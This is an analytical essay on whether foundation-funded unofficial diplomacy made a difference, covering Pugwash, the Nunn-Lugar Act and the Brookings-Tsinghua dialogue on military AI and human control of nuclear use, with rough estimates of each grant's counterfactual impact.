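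Pugwash may have had its greatest influence on Soviet policy after the treaties of 1963 and 1972. Karnofsky reports that Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Gorbachev was being gracious to a man who had spent 30 years on the project, but he did listen to two of those scientists, his advisers Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov. A donor who judged the conferences only by those treaties, or who stopped funding them in 1975, would have missed this influence.

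## Foundation-funded research and the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991

By the autumn of 1991 Gorbachev's government was collapsing, and nobody could be sure who would control its nuclear weapons a year later. That December the United States passed a law that let the Pentagon spend money on helping the Soviets guard and destroy them. Most people call it the Nunn-Lugar Act, after Sam Nunn, the Democratic senator who had promoted nuclear crisis centres in the 1980s, and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. The programme it created was later named Cooperative Threat Reduction.

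Two foundations claim some credit for the law. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) presents it as the result of a report that Carnegie grants paid for. The MacArthur Foundation says its grantees influenced many of the ideas behind it. Participants recorded who met whom and on what day, so the evidence is much better than for Pugwash. It suggests that the grants helped the senators act within weeks, but that the senators might well have passed a similar law later without the grants. The work also differed from a Track II dialogue, because the aim was to persuade American senators and Americans did most of the persuading.

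### Four nuclear states instead of one

The Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. On independence, the last three would have the third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals in the world, according to a Carnegie review quoted in Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), which collects evidence on what philanthropy contributed to the Nunn-Lugar Act. As an article from the Commonwealth Club points out, none of the three had experience of looking after nuclear weapons or any agreement with Washington that limited them. Many weapons scientists went unpaid for months at a time. Iran and North Korea were looking for people with their skills, according to *Traits of contributors to a significant policy*, a case study of the people behind the Nunn-Lugar programme.

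In August 1991 Soviet military and security officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. They detained him and seized his means of controlling nuclear weapons, according to Russia Matters, and held power for three days. Soon afterwards, at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest, another participant invited Nunn to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. Nunn came home convinced that both countries had "a huge, huge security problem". Carnegie and MacArthur supported Aspen's seminars for members of Congress, so foundation money may have helped make the visit possible.

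Nunn chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. His House counterpart, Les Aspin, wanted to send humanitarian aid, and the two combined their plans into an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would have used Pentagon money for food and medicine, transporting and dismantling weapons, converting arms factories, cleaning up military sites, and housing officers who had lost their jobs.

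Polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, and the White House gave the plan little support. Some senators told Nunn that they could not defend it in a one-minute sound bite. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan around 13 November.

### Carnegie's meetings

Many of the people who rescued the idea had received Carnegie funding since the early 1980s, for a different purpose. David Hamburg, a psychiatrist who had helped organise a Pugwash meeting on crisis prevention in 1978, became Carnegie's president in 1982. The next year Carnegie started its Avoiding Nuclear War programme. Hamburg and Jane Wales, who ran the programme, paid for university research and set up study groups of Soviet and American scholars. The group on crisis prevention met twice a year, once in each country. Hamburg and Wales also brought scholars together with members of Congress from both parties, and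 helped pay for a series of dinners in Washington on long-term security.

None of them expected the Soviet Union to collapse so soon. In 1988 Hamburg told Gorbachev that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century. On the way out, Hamburg asked Nunn whether he had got carried away, and Nunn replied that he might have been a little optimistic about the timing.

Hamburg, Nunn and Lugar also sat on a committee on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, with William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of Brookings. The committee met regularly, and because two of its five members were senators, it did not have to find a way to reach officials after a meeting, as most conveners do.

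Wales says she gave the physicist Ashton Carter the grant for his research on Soviet weapons. Carter directed the Harvard centre that Doty had founded with Ford's money. In 1991 he and his colleagues finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of what would happen to the weapons if the country broke up. It described how the Soviet control system worked and how revolution, the secession of republics or general disorder could break it. Carter's main point was that such a system is "only as stable as the social system in which it is embedded", because it depends on people and routines as well as locks and codes. The study recommended that the United States help the successor states secure what they inherited.

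Carter later recalled that his team had a study but no powerful audience for it, and Hamburg supplied one.

### From a briefing to a law

On 19 November, six days after Nunn and Aspin gave up, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to see Nunn and Lugar. Carter went through the study. When the others left, he stayed with three of the senators' aides to draft a new bill.

Two days later the senators invited 16 colleagues from both parties to breakfast. Nunn described what he had seen in Moscow, and Carter repeated his briefing without notes. The group decided to ask for $500 million to deal with the weapons and $200 million in humanitarian aid. Nunn and Lugar argued for the plan in *The Washington Post* the next day.

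The Senate approved the $500 million for weapons by 86 votes to 8. A case study from the National Defense University dates the vote to 25 November. Carter and Perry's memoir says 28 November, but that was Thanksgiving, so the earlier date is more likely. The House agreed by voice vote, and President Bush signed the law on 12 December. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the senators had attached the funding to a bill implementing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

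The final law provided $400 million, none of it new money. Nunn and Lugar explain in *The Nunn-Lugar Initiative* that the Pentagon could transfer it from its own operations, maintenance and working capital accounts. This made the law easier to pass, since supporters could call it defence spending, but the Pentagon had to take the money from other uses.

In March 1992 Carnegie subsidised a trip to Russia and Ukraine by Nunn, Lugar, two other senators, Hamburg, Carter and Perry. Afterwards Nunn and Lugar won Bush's support for more funding. They also restored three parts of the failed plan: converting arms factories, cleaning up military sites and housing officers.

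### The grants and the public money

The best-documented grant is MacArthur's 1989 award to Brookings of $5 million over five years. Brookings used it, along with its own endowment and money from Carnegie, to develop "cooperative security", the idea that rivals could work together to reduce their arsenals and secure them more openly. Carnegie's history and Soskis's report do not give the size of the grant for the Harvard study.

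The government's first $400 million was 80 times the MacArthur grant. At $400 million a year, the programme would cost $8 billion over 20 years, or 1,600 times the grant, though this is an illustration and not an official total. Actual totals depend on which programmes are counted. Strictly, Cooperative Threat Reduction means only the Pentagon's programmes, but analysts often add those of the Departments of State and Energy, according to Second Line of Defense (2011), a website on military affairs.

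Ratios like these can mislead in arguments about cost-effectiveness. Public spending is a cost as well as a result, so a donor who persuades a government to spend $8 billion badly has done harm. The MacArthur grant also understates the cost of the work, because foundations had paid for many other projects before anyone knew which would be useful. MacArthur alone has made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants since 1984, worth about $550 million. Most of these came after 1991 or had nothing to do with the law, so the fair figure lies somewhere between the single grant and the $550 million total.

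### What the programme did

Russia and the United States signed their first agreement under the law on 17 June 1992, according to PIR Center's *Life After Nunn-Lugar* (2022). American contractors helped separate warheads from missiles and move them to secure sites in Russia, where experts from US government laboratories improved security.

Several sources tally the results. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* gives an early count, and The Lugar Center's *Lugar Attends Pentagon Ceremony to Mark 25th Nunn-Lugar Anniversary* gives one from 2016. Lugar himself published a detailed count up to December 2009. Gloria Duffy, who ran much of the early work at the Pentagon, gave the highest figures in a 2018 speech.

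| Date | Nuclear warheads | Missiles, launchers and vehicles | Chemical and biological weapons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | More than 3,300 moved to Russia; about 1,200 removed from deployed Russian systems | 150 missile silos, 128 submarine missile launchers, 35 bombers | Not listed | Arms Control Association |
| December 2009 | 7,514 | 768 long-range land-based missiles, 498 missile sites, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 32 nuclear submarines, 155 bombers | 960 metric tons of chemical weapons | Soskis, citing Lugar |
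| 2016 | More than 7,600 "deactivated" | More than 2,500 missiles | More than 4,000 tons of chemical agents destroyed; more than 50 biological sites secured | The Lugar Center |
| 2018 | More than 11,000 "dismantled" | 2,650 missiles and bombers | 5,400 metric tons of chemical agents destroyed; one anthrax plant eliminated | *Traits of contributors to a significant policy* |

The warhead figures probably differ because they measure different things. A warhead removed from its missile is no longer ready to use, but it may remain in storage for years. Duffy's total may also include warheads that Russia took apart with little American help.

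Kennette Benedict, who directed MacArthur's security programme for 18 years, links the law to a much larger reduction, from 68,000 warheads to about 12,700, apparently worldwide totals. The Lugar Center's 7,600 would account for 14% of that reduction of about 55,300, and Duffy's 11,000 for 20%, so other causes must explain most of it.

Some of the best results do not appear in these counts. In 1994 the programme helped remove 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 weapons. In 1997 the United States bought 21 nuclear-capable fighter aircraft from Moldova before another country could get them.

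An early critique, the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Nunn-Lugar Act*, complained that the Pentagon was paying for officers' housing and factory conversion while the programme's main job, destroying nuclear weapons, remained undone. The later counts answer much of this criticism, but not the complaint that some of the money went to projects of little value to American security. The Russian organisation PIR Center says the programme was important and sometimes indispensable in the 1990s, when Russia could hardly afford basic nuclear security.

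A comparison with biological weapons also suggests that money and access mattered. In 1992 Russia assured the United States and Britain that it had ended its biological weapons work. David Kelly, a British expert who took part in the inspections that followed, wrote that the agreement "failed dramatically".

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has led some people to regret that Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about persuading its leaders to do so. Mariana Budjeryn of Harvard, who studied the decision for nearly a decade, thinks Ukraine was right. It could not afford to maintain almost 1,700 weapons, and its politicians feared an accident like the one at Chernobyl. A nuclear-armed Ukraine might have deterred Russia, or it might have faced an attack much earlier.

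### What would have happened without the grants

One argument for crediting the foundations is based on comparing the first plan, which failed, with a similar one that passed after the senators had heard Carter. Nunn and Aspin gave up on the first plan in mid-November, and the second passed overwhelmingly about 12 days later. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly.

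But Lugar's support also made the plan bipartisan, and the senators dropped some of its less popular parts. Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, visited Lugar at about the time of Carter's first briefing and discussed how hard it was to store and destroy the weapons. Two analysts from a Moscow institute briefed senators as well. There was also some bargaining at the breakfast. Carter and Perry write that senators had other reasons for agreeing to help besides concern about the weapons, and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about them.

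Memoirs suggest that Nunn already knew about the danger before the study. Richard Combs, one of the aides who drafted the bill, says the study "reinforced" what Nunn already believed. Carter and Perry say the senators' staff were working on a similar scheme before the meeting. The study probably had more influence on the senators at the breakfast, and perhaps on Lugar, than on Nunn.

The Soviet analysts' visit is the most serious alternative explanation, but even the visitors had some connection to the earlier meetings. One of them, Andrei Kokoshin, had chaired a Soviet-American committee that grew out of the 1978 Pugwash conference, and he belonged to the network that Carnegie later supported. He might have come to Washington anyway, since his government badly needed help.

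| What the law needed | Where it came from | Would it have existed without the grants? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm about the weapons | The August coup and Soviet officials' warnings | Almost certainly |
| Sponsors whom other senators trusted | Nunn's and Lugar's own careers | Yes |
| A detailed analysis with a proposal | Carter's team at Harvard | Perhaps, but probably later or in less detail |
| Scholars whom the senators already knew | Years of Carnegie meetings | Only in part |
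| A vote before Congress went home | All of these, within about 12 days | Doubtful |

Soskis leaves open whether Carter's team could have done its research without a foundation, since Harvard might have paid for some of it. He had not read the study when he wrote, so he could not say how much of it went into the law. He concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly. Scott Kohler, who wrote a case study of the law for a book on foundations, calls the claim that the grants led directly to the law a "gross oversimplification", but thinks the foundations helped to shape the research and arrange the crucial meeting.

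It is less clear how much the speed mattered. The first agreement with Russia came six months after Bush signed the law, so passing it in March 1992 might have delayed the work itself by less than three months. But 1992 was an election year, and aid to Moscow would have been no easier to defend then. If the senators had not acted in November, they might have had to wait until 1993.

As a rough guess, without the grants there was a 25% chance that the law would still have passed in November, a 50% chance that something similar would have passed within two years, and a 25% chance of only a token programme or nothing. If so, the grants more likely sped up the law than determined whether there would be one. The 25% chance that the law depended on them is about the same as the middle estimate for Pugwash and the 1972 treaty.

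These odds should probably favour the foundations a little less than the memoirs suggest, because nearly all the witnesses received grants, gave them or were friends of people who did. Georgia Tech quotes Nunn as saying that Carnegie was "among the creators" of the programme, but he was talking about an award that honoured him.

The foundations may have contributed as much after the vote as before it. Perry became defence secretary in 1994, and Carter ran the programme as an assistant secretary. Laura Holgate, who had worked on the Harvard study, joined them at the Pentagon in 1993. Without Carnegie's money, they might not have arrived with a plan for this problem or known the senators who had to keep funding the programme. Carnegie also supported later work by private groups. A $25,000 grant helped a new Russian-American advisory council plan its work, which came to include finding civilian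 jobs for Russian weapons scientists (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2010).

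## US-China talks on AI and nuclear weapons since 2019

The closest recent equivalent to Pugwash is a dialogue on AI and national security between experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the dialogue had reached the same conclusion at least six months earlier, and some see the leaders' statement as a result of their work.

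The dialogue may have made the statement slightly easier for Beijing to accept. But the United States had adopted the principle in 2022 and had publicly asked China to do the same. The statement also required little of either government, so the two leaders would very probably have agreed to it without the dialogue. The organisers can more safely claim to have kept up a serious conversation about military AI for seven years, including more than two years in which the governments held no formal talks on AI.

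### How the dialogue began

In July 2019 Tsinghua hosted the World Peace Forum, an annual conference on international security, which included a session on AI. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled at a public event in January 2025 that people from Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and suggested a US-China dialogue. The first round took place three months later (transcript in Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025).

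Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI was advancing quickly, and the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. The second was that people in both capitals were talking about an arms race, but the two sides hardly communicated about the technology. Each might build up its military AI in response to the other until they ended up in a conflict that neither wanted. Meserole also thought it made sense to begin with two countries because he believed that useful rules on nuclear weapons had started between the two superpowers and then spread.

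Much of the money came from the Minderoo Foundation, which belongs to Andrew Forrest, an Australian who made his fortune selling iron ore, largely to China. Forrest traces the project to a conversation with "a very senior leader" about the danger of an AI arms race. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a spring 2024 commentary, also names the Berggruen Institute as a funder. If each round cost the $100,000 to $300,000 that Founders Pledge considers usual, 14 rounds would have cost $1.4 million to $4.2 million. The online rounds would have been cheaper, but the research between meetings would have added to the total.

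The teams met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, or about one every six months, and kept up the same pace over the next year and a half. Colin Kahl, who was undersecretary of defense for policy under Biden until 2023, later led the American side. Xiao said her side drew on a pool of nearly 30 experts, who also met among themselves. Some could not come to every round but contributed research.

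### Memos and war games

The participants published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years. Meserole thinks this eased some of the pressure, and that dinners and private conversations also helped. The teams were lucky to have met in person before the pandemic forced them to meet online.

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos setting out how it understood a topic. Meserole thinks the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. Suppose American officers believe that Chinese engineers do not realise how easily a target-recognition program can mistake a civilian ship for a warship. The officers will expect China to deploy such a program soon, and may want to deploy their own before they finish testing it. Chinese officers may reason the same way about the Americans. If each side knows that the other understands the problem, each has less reason to rush.

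Meserole says the memos helped participants answer people who wanted to rush military AI into service, but he did not name a decision that changed as a result. Scholars who understand a problem may also have little say over what a weapons laboratory builds. But the exercise costs almost nothing and addresses a specific cause of an arms race, so other dialogues could easily copy it.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, designed scenarios for the dialogue. She began with simple hypothetical cases, partly to stop people from repeating prepared statements. Even the first attempt included AI and nuclear use, and the teams were willing to discuss it. Other scenarios concerned disinformation and the accidental use of conventional weapons that rely on AI. When the participants later met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same team and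 had them deal with a mistake by an AI system in a conventional war.

Schneider wrote each scenario so that the accident could have happened to either country. This let participants look for ways to stop an escalation without first having to defend their own side. It also removed one of the main difficulties of a real crisis, in which each government knows whose ship was hit and suspects the other of acting deliberately. The games are therefore probably better evidence of what the two sides could agree on in advance than of how either would behave in a crisis.

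The two teams took turns proposing scenarios for the games, and Schneider said the differences in their choices showed which dangers each side took most seriously. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert on the Chinese team, recalled that participants repeatedly returned to the need for human control. He concluded from the games that AI could quickly give commanders better information but could also create uncertainty that leads to escalation.

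### A glossary without shared definitions

The participants soon found that they were using some terms differently, including "autonomous weapon". American defence policy uses the term for a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. In UN talks in 2018, China proposed a narrower definition, under which the weapon must also kill indiscriminately, be impossible to stop and learn to exceed human expectations. A drone that picks and attacks its own targets but has an off switch is autonomous under the American definition but not under the Chinese one. China could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons and still build many of the weapons that Americans would expect the ban to cover.

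At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed their first six terms:

- weapons systems
- unmanned systems
- autonomy and automation
- autonomous weapons systems
- lethality
- human-machine interaction

The teams compared the definitions published by government agencies in each country and did not try to write shared ones. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the work in September 2023, said discussing "meaningful human control" helped the teams understand why they defined it differently. The terminology also gave them something to work on when other subjects became too difficult.

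The glossary came out in August 2024. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that the project had produced three reports on terminology by June 2026. Xiao said that a nuclear glossary published by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council in 2022 had encouraged the teams, although it had taken ten years to produce. The AI teams worked much faster, probably in part because they could record a disagreement without settling it. Recording disagreements is a sensible way to begin and may be more honest than writing a compromise definition, but the two governments would still have to agree on definitions before using the terms in a treaty.

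### What the participants found hard

Politics caused most of the difficulties, and Xiao said the talks became harder whenever new sanctions were announced. She believes the dialogue met its original aims of opening a channel of communication and building understanding among the experts. She was less sure that the two countries could establish confidence-building measures, because of distrust and technological competition. Such measures require the involvement of both governments, whereas participants can open a channel on their own.

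Schneider said that the United States had published its policies on the military use of AI, but that participants in the dialogue were still waiting for similar documents from China. When a journalist at the January 2025 event asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compared, Schneider said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military. This is normal in unofficial talks, but it limits what the American side can learn about the Chinese armed forces.

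Another disagreement concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human thinking across most tasks. The Americans generally took the prospect more seriously. Dong said that many Chinese experts doubted that large language models were the only route to AGI, and that Chinese investors wanted products that would make money quickly. Lu did not think current methods would lead to AGI, while Xiao described a fierce debate within China. Schneider thought the label mattered less than whether leaders believe a system is good enough to make big decisions for them.

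This gap has since narrowed. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to discuss AGI and its safety in public. It is hard to credit the dialogue with this, since AI had advanced so much in the meantime.

Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar who worked on China policy in the White House, says the dialogue's progress has been "very jagged". In a Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva in mid-2026, he described meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden improvements. A donor who judged the dialogue by a bad round might reasonably have stopped funding it.

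### The official talks

The two governments have met much less often than the experts, and their talks have stopped and started.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | California | Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials held the first meeting |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi agreed on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
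| 2025 | Busan | Both governments said they would pursue cooperation on AI after Trump and Xi met |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue again |
| September 2026 | New York and Washington | The governments agreed on an incident channel and a further exchange by November |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI |
| Mid-December 2026 | Miami | Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year |

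Hass calls the 2024 Geneva meeting "shambolic". He says the diplomats had not prepared properly, so each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and goals. Sun Chenghao of CISS, writing in the Tsinghua collection, describes the meeting as a cautious but meaningful step that made AI a standing item in official talks. The meeting did show that both governments were willing to discuss AI. But the officials did not meet again for more than two years, which casts doubt on Sun's claim that AI had become a standing item.

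Trump and Xi restarted the process when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article published soon afterwards, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's estimate that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. On 3 September, Xiao still described the Geneva meeting as the last official dialogue.

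The two sides also seemed to want different things. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models out of the hands of non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. The Chinese ambassador in Washington spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept frameworks for assessing risk that the United States had defined alone. Xiao thought Beijing had weakened its own position by not publishing an agenda, which left the Americans to propose most of the items. Similar problems had helped spoil the Geneva meeting.

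The September summit was better prepared. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on the Sunday before it, and that officials there discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. Five days later, the White House announced the incident channel and a new dialogue, whose next exchange was due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Bessent and He are economic officials who can arrange talks but do not command the armed forces that would have to follow any rule on military AI.

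Bessent set out the plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because they might make the United States lose its lead.

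Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. In September, Xiao had advised the governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway on 19 November. The leaders seem to have wanted good relations enough to tolerate the dispute over chips.

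The next day Bessent gave two versions of what the leaders had agreed about military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

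The September and November plans partly resemble what the Tsinghua scholars had suggested. In May, Xiao listed four practical areas for cooperation: evaluating AI safety, practising scenarios, clarifying terms and communicating about AI incidents. The official plans included the first and last. But many others had proposed these too, including American think tanks with no part in the Brookings dialogue, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

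### Where the 2024 statement came from

The conveners' claims about the nuclear statement vary in strength. Kahl said only that human control of nuclear launch decisions was an area of agreement in the dialogue and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went much further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The Brookings commentary written before the Geneva meeting made the more general claim that the experts' discretion could help the governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

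Forrest's version is the easiest to reject, because the experts had agreed on human control of nuclear use by the spring of 2024 and the glossary came out that August. The glossary may have helped officials later, but it cannot explain the experts' agreement. Its first six terms also covered conventional weapons and automation in general, and none was specific to nuclear weapons.

The timing gives some support to the milder claims. Chinese and American experts agreed on the principle first, and their leaders endorsed it within a year. The participants were also well connected. Kahl had been one of the Pentagon's most senior officials, and Fu Ying a vice foreign minister. Chinese officials could have learned from their own experts that the Americans would welcome such a statement and that it would be fairly safe to sign.

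However, the United States, Britain and France had already adopted the principle as official policy. In 2022 they told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of nuclear use. The Pentagon's review of nuclear policy that year included a similar commitment. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly called on China and Russia to make the same commitment.

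Kahl ran the Pentagon's policy office when it published the 2022 review, so the idea may well have passed from the American government to the dialogue. If so, the American team was explaining an existing American argument to experts on the other side, roughly as the American scientists did at Pugwash. That could still have been useful, but the participants would deserve credit only for passing the idea on.

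The wording is more interesting, because the various commitments cover different things.

| Date | Who | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| By spring 2024 | Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | The final decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
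| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Any military decision by AI, or the launch of a major operation |

The word "informing" makes the Western commitment of 2022 much broader than the leaders' statement of 2024, because it covers the warning systems that show a president whether missiles are on the way. Under the 2024 wording, a leader could rely entirely on a computer's assessment that an attack had begun, as long as he gave the order himself. The leaders' statement is therefore closer to the experts' wording than to the earlier American one.

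Officials may have adopted a phrase that the experts had already tested, but it seems more likely that China would not accept anything broader and that both groups found this out separately. In September 2024 about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document that used the broader language, but China did not. Sun also writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control would be unrealistic, and that both countries should consider AI's possible benefits there. A government that thinks this way would naturally prefer a promise that covers only the final decision.

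The two governments also had an official route to the agreement. In November 2023, a year before the Lima meeting, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that Biden and Xi were about to pledge limits on the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. Their summit that month produced no such pledge, but the report suggests that officials had already discussed one. The newsletter article on the 2026 talks says that the Geneva meeting "produced" the nuclear agreement and does not mention any unofficial dialogue.

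The case that the unofficial talks contributed to the Geneva meeting is not very strong either. It also relies on the talks having come first, and by Hass's account the meeting went badly. His criticism is awkward for Brookings too, because if five years of talks had prepared the governments to deal with each other, they would probably have arrived in Geneva with at least an agreed agenda. But neither government was obliged to listen to the experts, and the American participants could not have done much about preparations in Beijing.

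Finally, the statement required little of either government. Neither is known to have planned to let a computer start a nuclear war, so neither had to cancel a weapon or change how it trained its officers. The statement also did not provide for inspections. Biden had about two months left in office and presumably wanted the meeting to produce an agreement. Governments can reach an agreement like this by several routes, so probably no single route was essential.

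The calculation used earlier for Pugwash and the ABM treaty gives a rough idea of the dialogue's contribution. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advice from Chinese experts was crucial to Beijing's decision, a 40% chance that they would not have given this advice without the dialogue, and a 60% chance that there would have been no statement if Beijing had been less keen. The chance that the statement depended on the dialogue is then 30% × 40% × 60%, or about 7%. Raising the first two figures to 50% and 60% would give 18%.

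These figures are guesses, but they are lower than those for Pugwash for two reasons. First, Soviet scientists in the 1960s had to persuade a sceptical leadership to give up a weapon it was building, and they had few ways other than Pugwash to hear the American argument. In 2024 the American position was public and officials could discuss it directly. Second, the Lima statement was worth less than the ABM treaty, which limited what the United States and the Soviet Union could build.

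Kahl had left the government more than a year before the Lima meeting, and Forrest was a donor, so neither witnessed the negotiation. The best evidence would come from the officials who drafted the statement. They would know whether anyone had cited the dialogue, who proposed the narrower wording and whether China had rejected something broader. A Chinese official who remembered a useful briefing from a participant would be especially persuasive, though few Chinese officials would be free to discuss one.

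The 2024 statement may matter more if the two governments build on it, and Sun suggests two ways. They could persuade other nuclear powers to adopt the principle, although Britain and France, two of the three countries he names, had already accepted a stronger version. They could also go through each stage of nuclear decision-making, identify where AI might cause a mistake, and agree on what it must never do. The second would be much more useful because it would cover the warning systems that the statement leaves out. Sun thinks the governments should not rush into substantive military talks, so unofficial experts would probably make the first attempts.

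### Other unofficial talks

The Brookings dialogue is one of several, each on a different subject. Pacific Forum's talks, which resumed in Shanghai in 2024, are mainly about nuclear strategy. That includes a possible war over Taiwan, which a dialogue about AI could easily avoid discussing.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's talks with Chinese experts cover nuclear fail-safe and the use of AI in nuclear security. The talks are directly relevant to the weakness in the 2024 statement, because a fail-safe review can examine the information a leader receives as well as who gives the order.

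INHR, a small nonprofit headed by a former American diplomat, has also brought Chinese and Western experts together to discuss military AI. Its talks overlap with those at Brookings. This overlap is most useful if the two groups invite different Chinese experts.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to Pugwash in their membership. They began in Britain in October 2023 and bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. The talks focus mainly on the risk that people could lose control of very advanced AI, whichever country builds it.

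At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed several "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, help people to build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Scientists like these know more about the technology than most participants in a security dialogue, but they usually know less about how an army would use it and have less practice judging what a government would accept.

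Xiao says that technical experts in these and other dialogues are already discussing many of the problems that the governments need to address, and that the main obstacles are therefore political. If she is right, another technical meeting will do little to bring the governments together. It might still be useful to them once they decide to talk, because neither government has many AI specialists. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have the knowledge and governments have the power to act on it.

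Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet directly, and that they need to be able to take part in meetings without worrying that it will make future travel or academic exchanges more difficult. She recommends meeting online or in third countries. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have done both since the beginning, but younger researchers whose delegation doesn't include someone as senior as a former vice foreign minister may reasonably feel less protected.

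## How to judge whether such a grant was worth making

A donor who paid for part of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue can find out who attended, what they discussed and what the two presidents later agreed. It is much harder to work out the grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The odds worked out above for the ABM treaty (24%), the Nunn-Lugar Act (25%) and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons (7%) are guesses about events that nobody can observe. Useful evidence can still improve such guesses, and a donor can design a grant to produce it.

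### Why cause is hard to establish

Even a detailed record may not show whether a grant was worth making. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, before he joined the government. Founders Pledge, drawing on the historian Niall Ferguson, recounts that by 1966 Kissinger had noticed Soviet attitudes towards China worsening. Pugwash contacts then brought him to Prague, where in 1967 a Czech participant with links to intelligence told him that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Two years later Kissinger became national security adviser, and he later helped bring about that rapprochement.

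We know who spoke to Kissinger, what he heard and what he did afterwards, which is far more than donors usually learn. Founders Pledge still doesn't think Pugwash can confidently claim the credit. Soviet and Chinese forces were fighting on their border by 1969, so the opportunity might have been obvious to anyone in Kissinger's job.

Rival nuclear powers also sign few important agreements, and each one has several plausible causes. If a dialogue lasts long enough, an agreement will usually follow its start by chance, and the conveners can cite it as a sign of success. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that two rivals will sign something related to a dialogue's subject, whether or not the experts meet. A five-year dialogue then has a 41% chance of seeing an agreement before it ends, and a 15-year dialogue has a 79% chance.

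Secrecy hides most of the evidence that could distinguish influence from coincidence. A confidential memo that changed a minister's mind leaves the same public trace as one that nobody read. Inclusive Peace (2023) reported an "apparent lack of clarity" about how the results of unofficial peace talks transfer to official ones, and called for evidence-based research. It also suggested a broader idea of peacemaking that depends less on transfer. That may suit a local conflict in which many people can help keep the peace, but it is little use for nuclear weapons, which only governments control.

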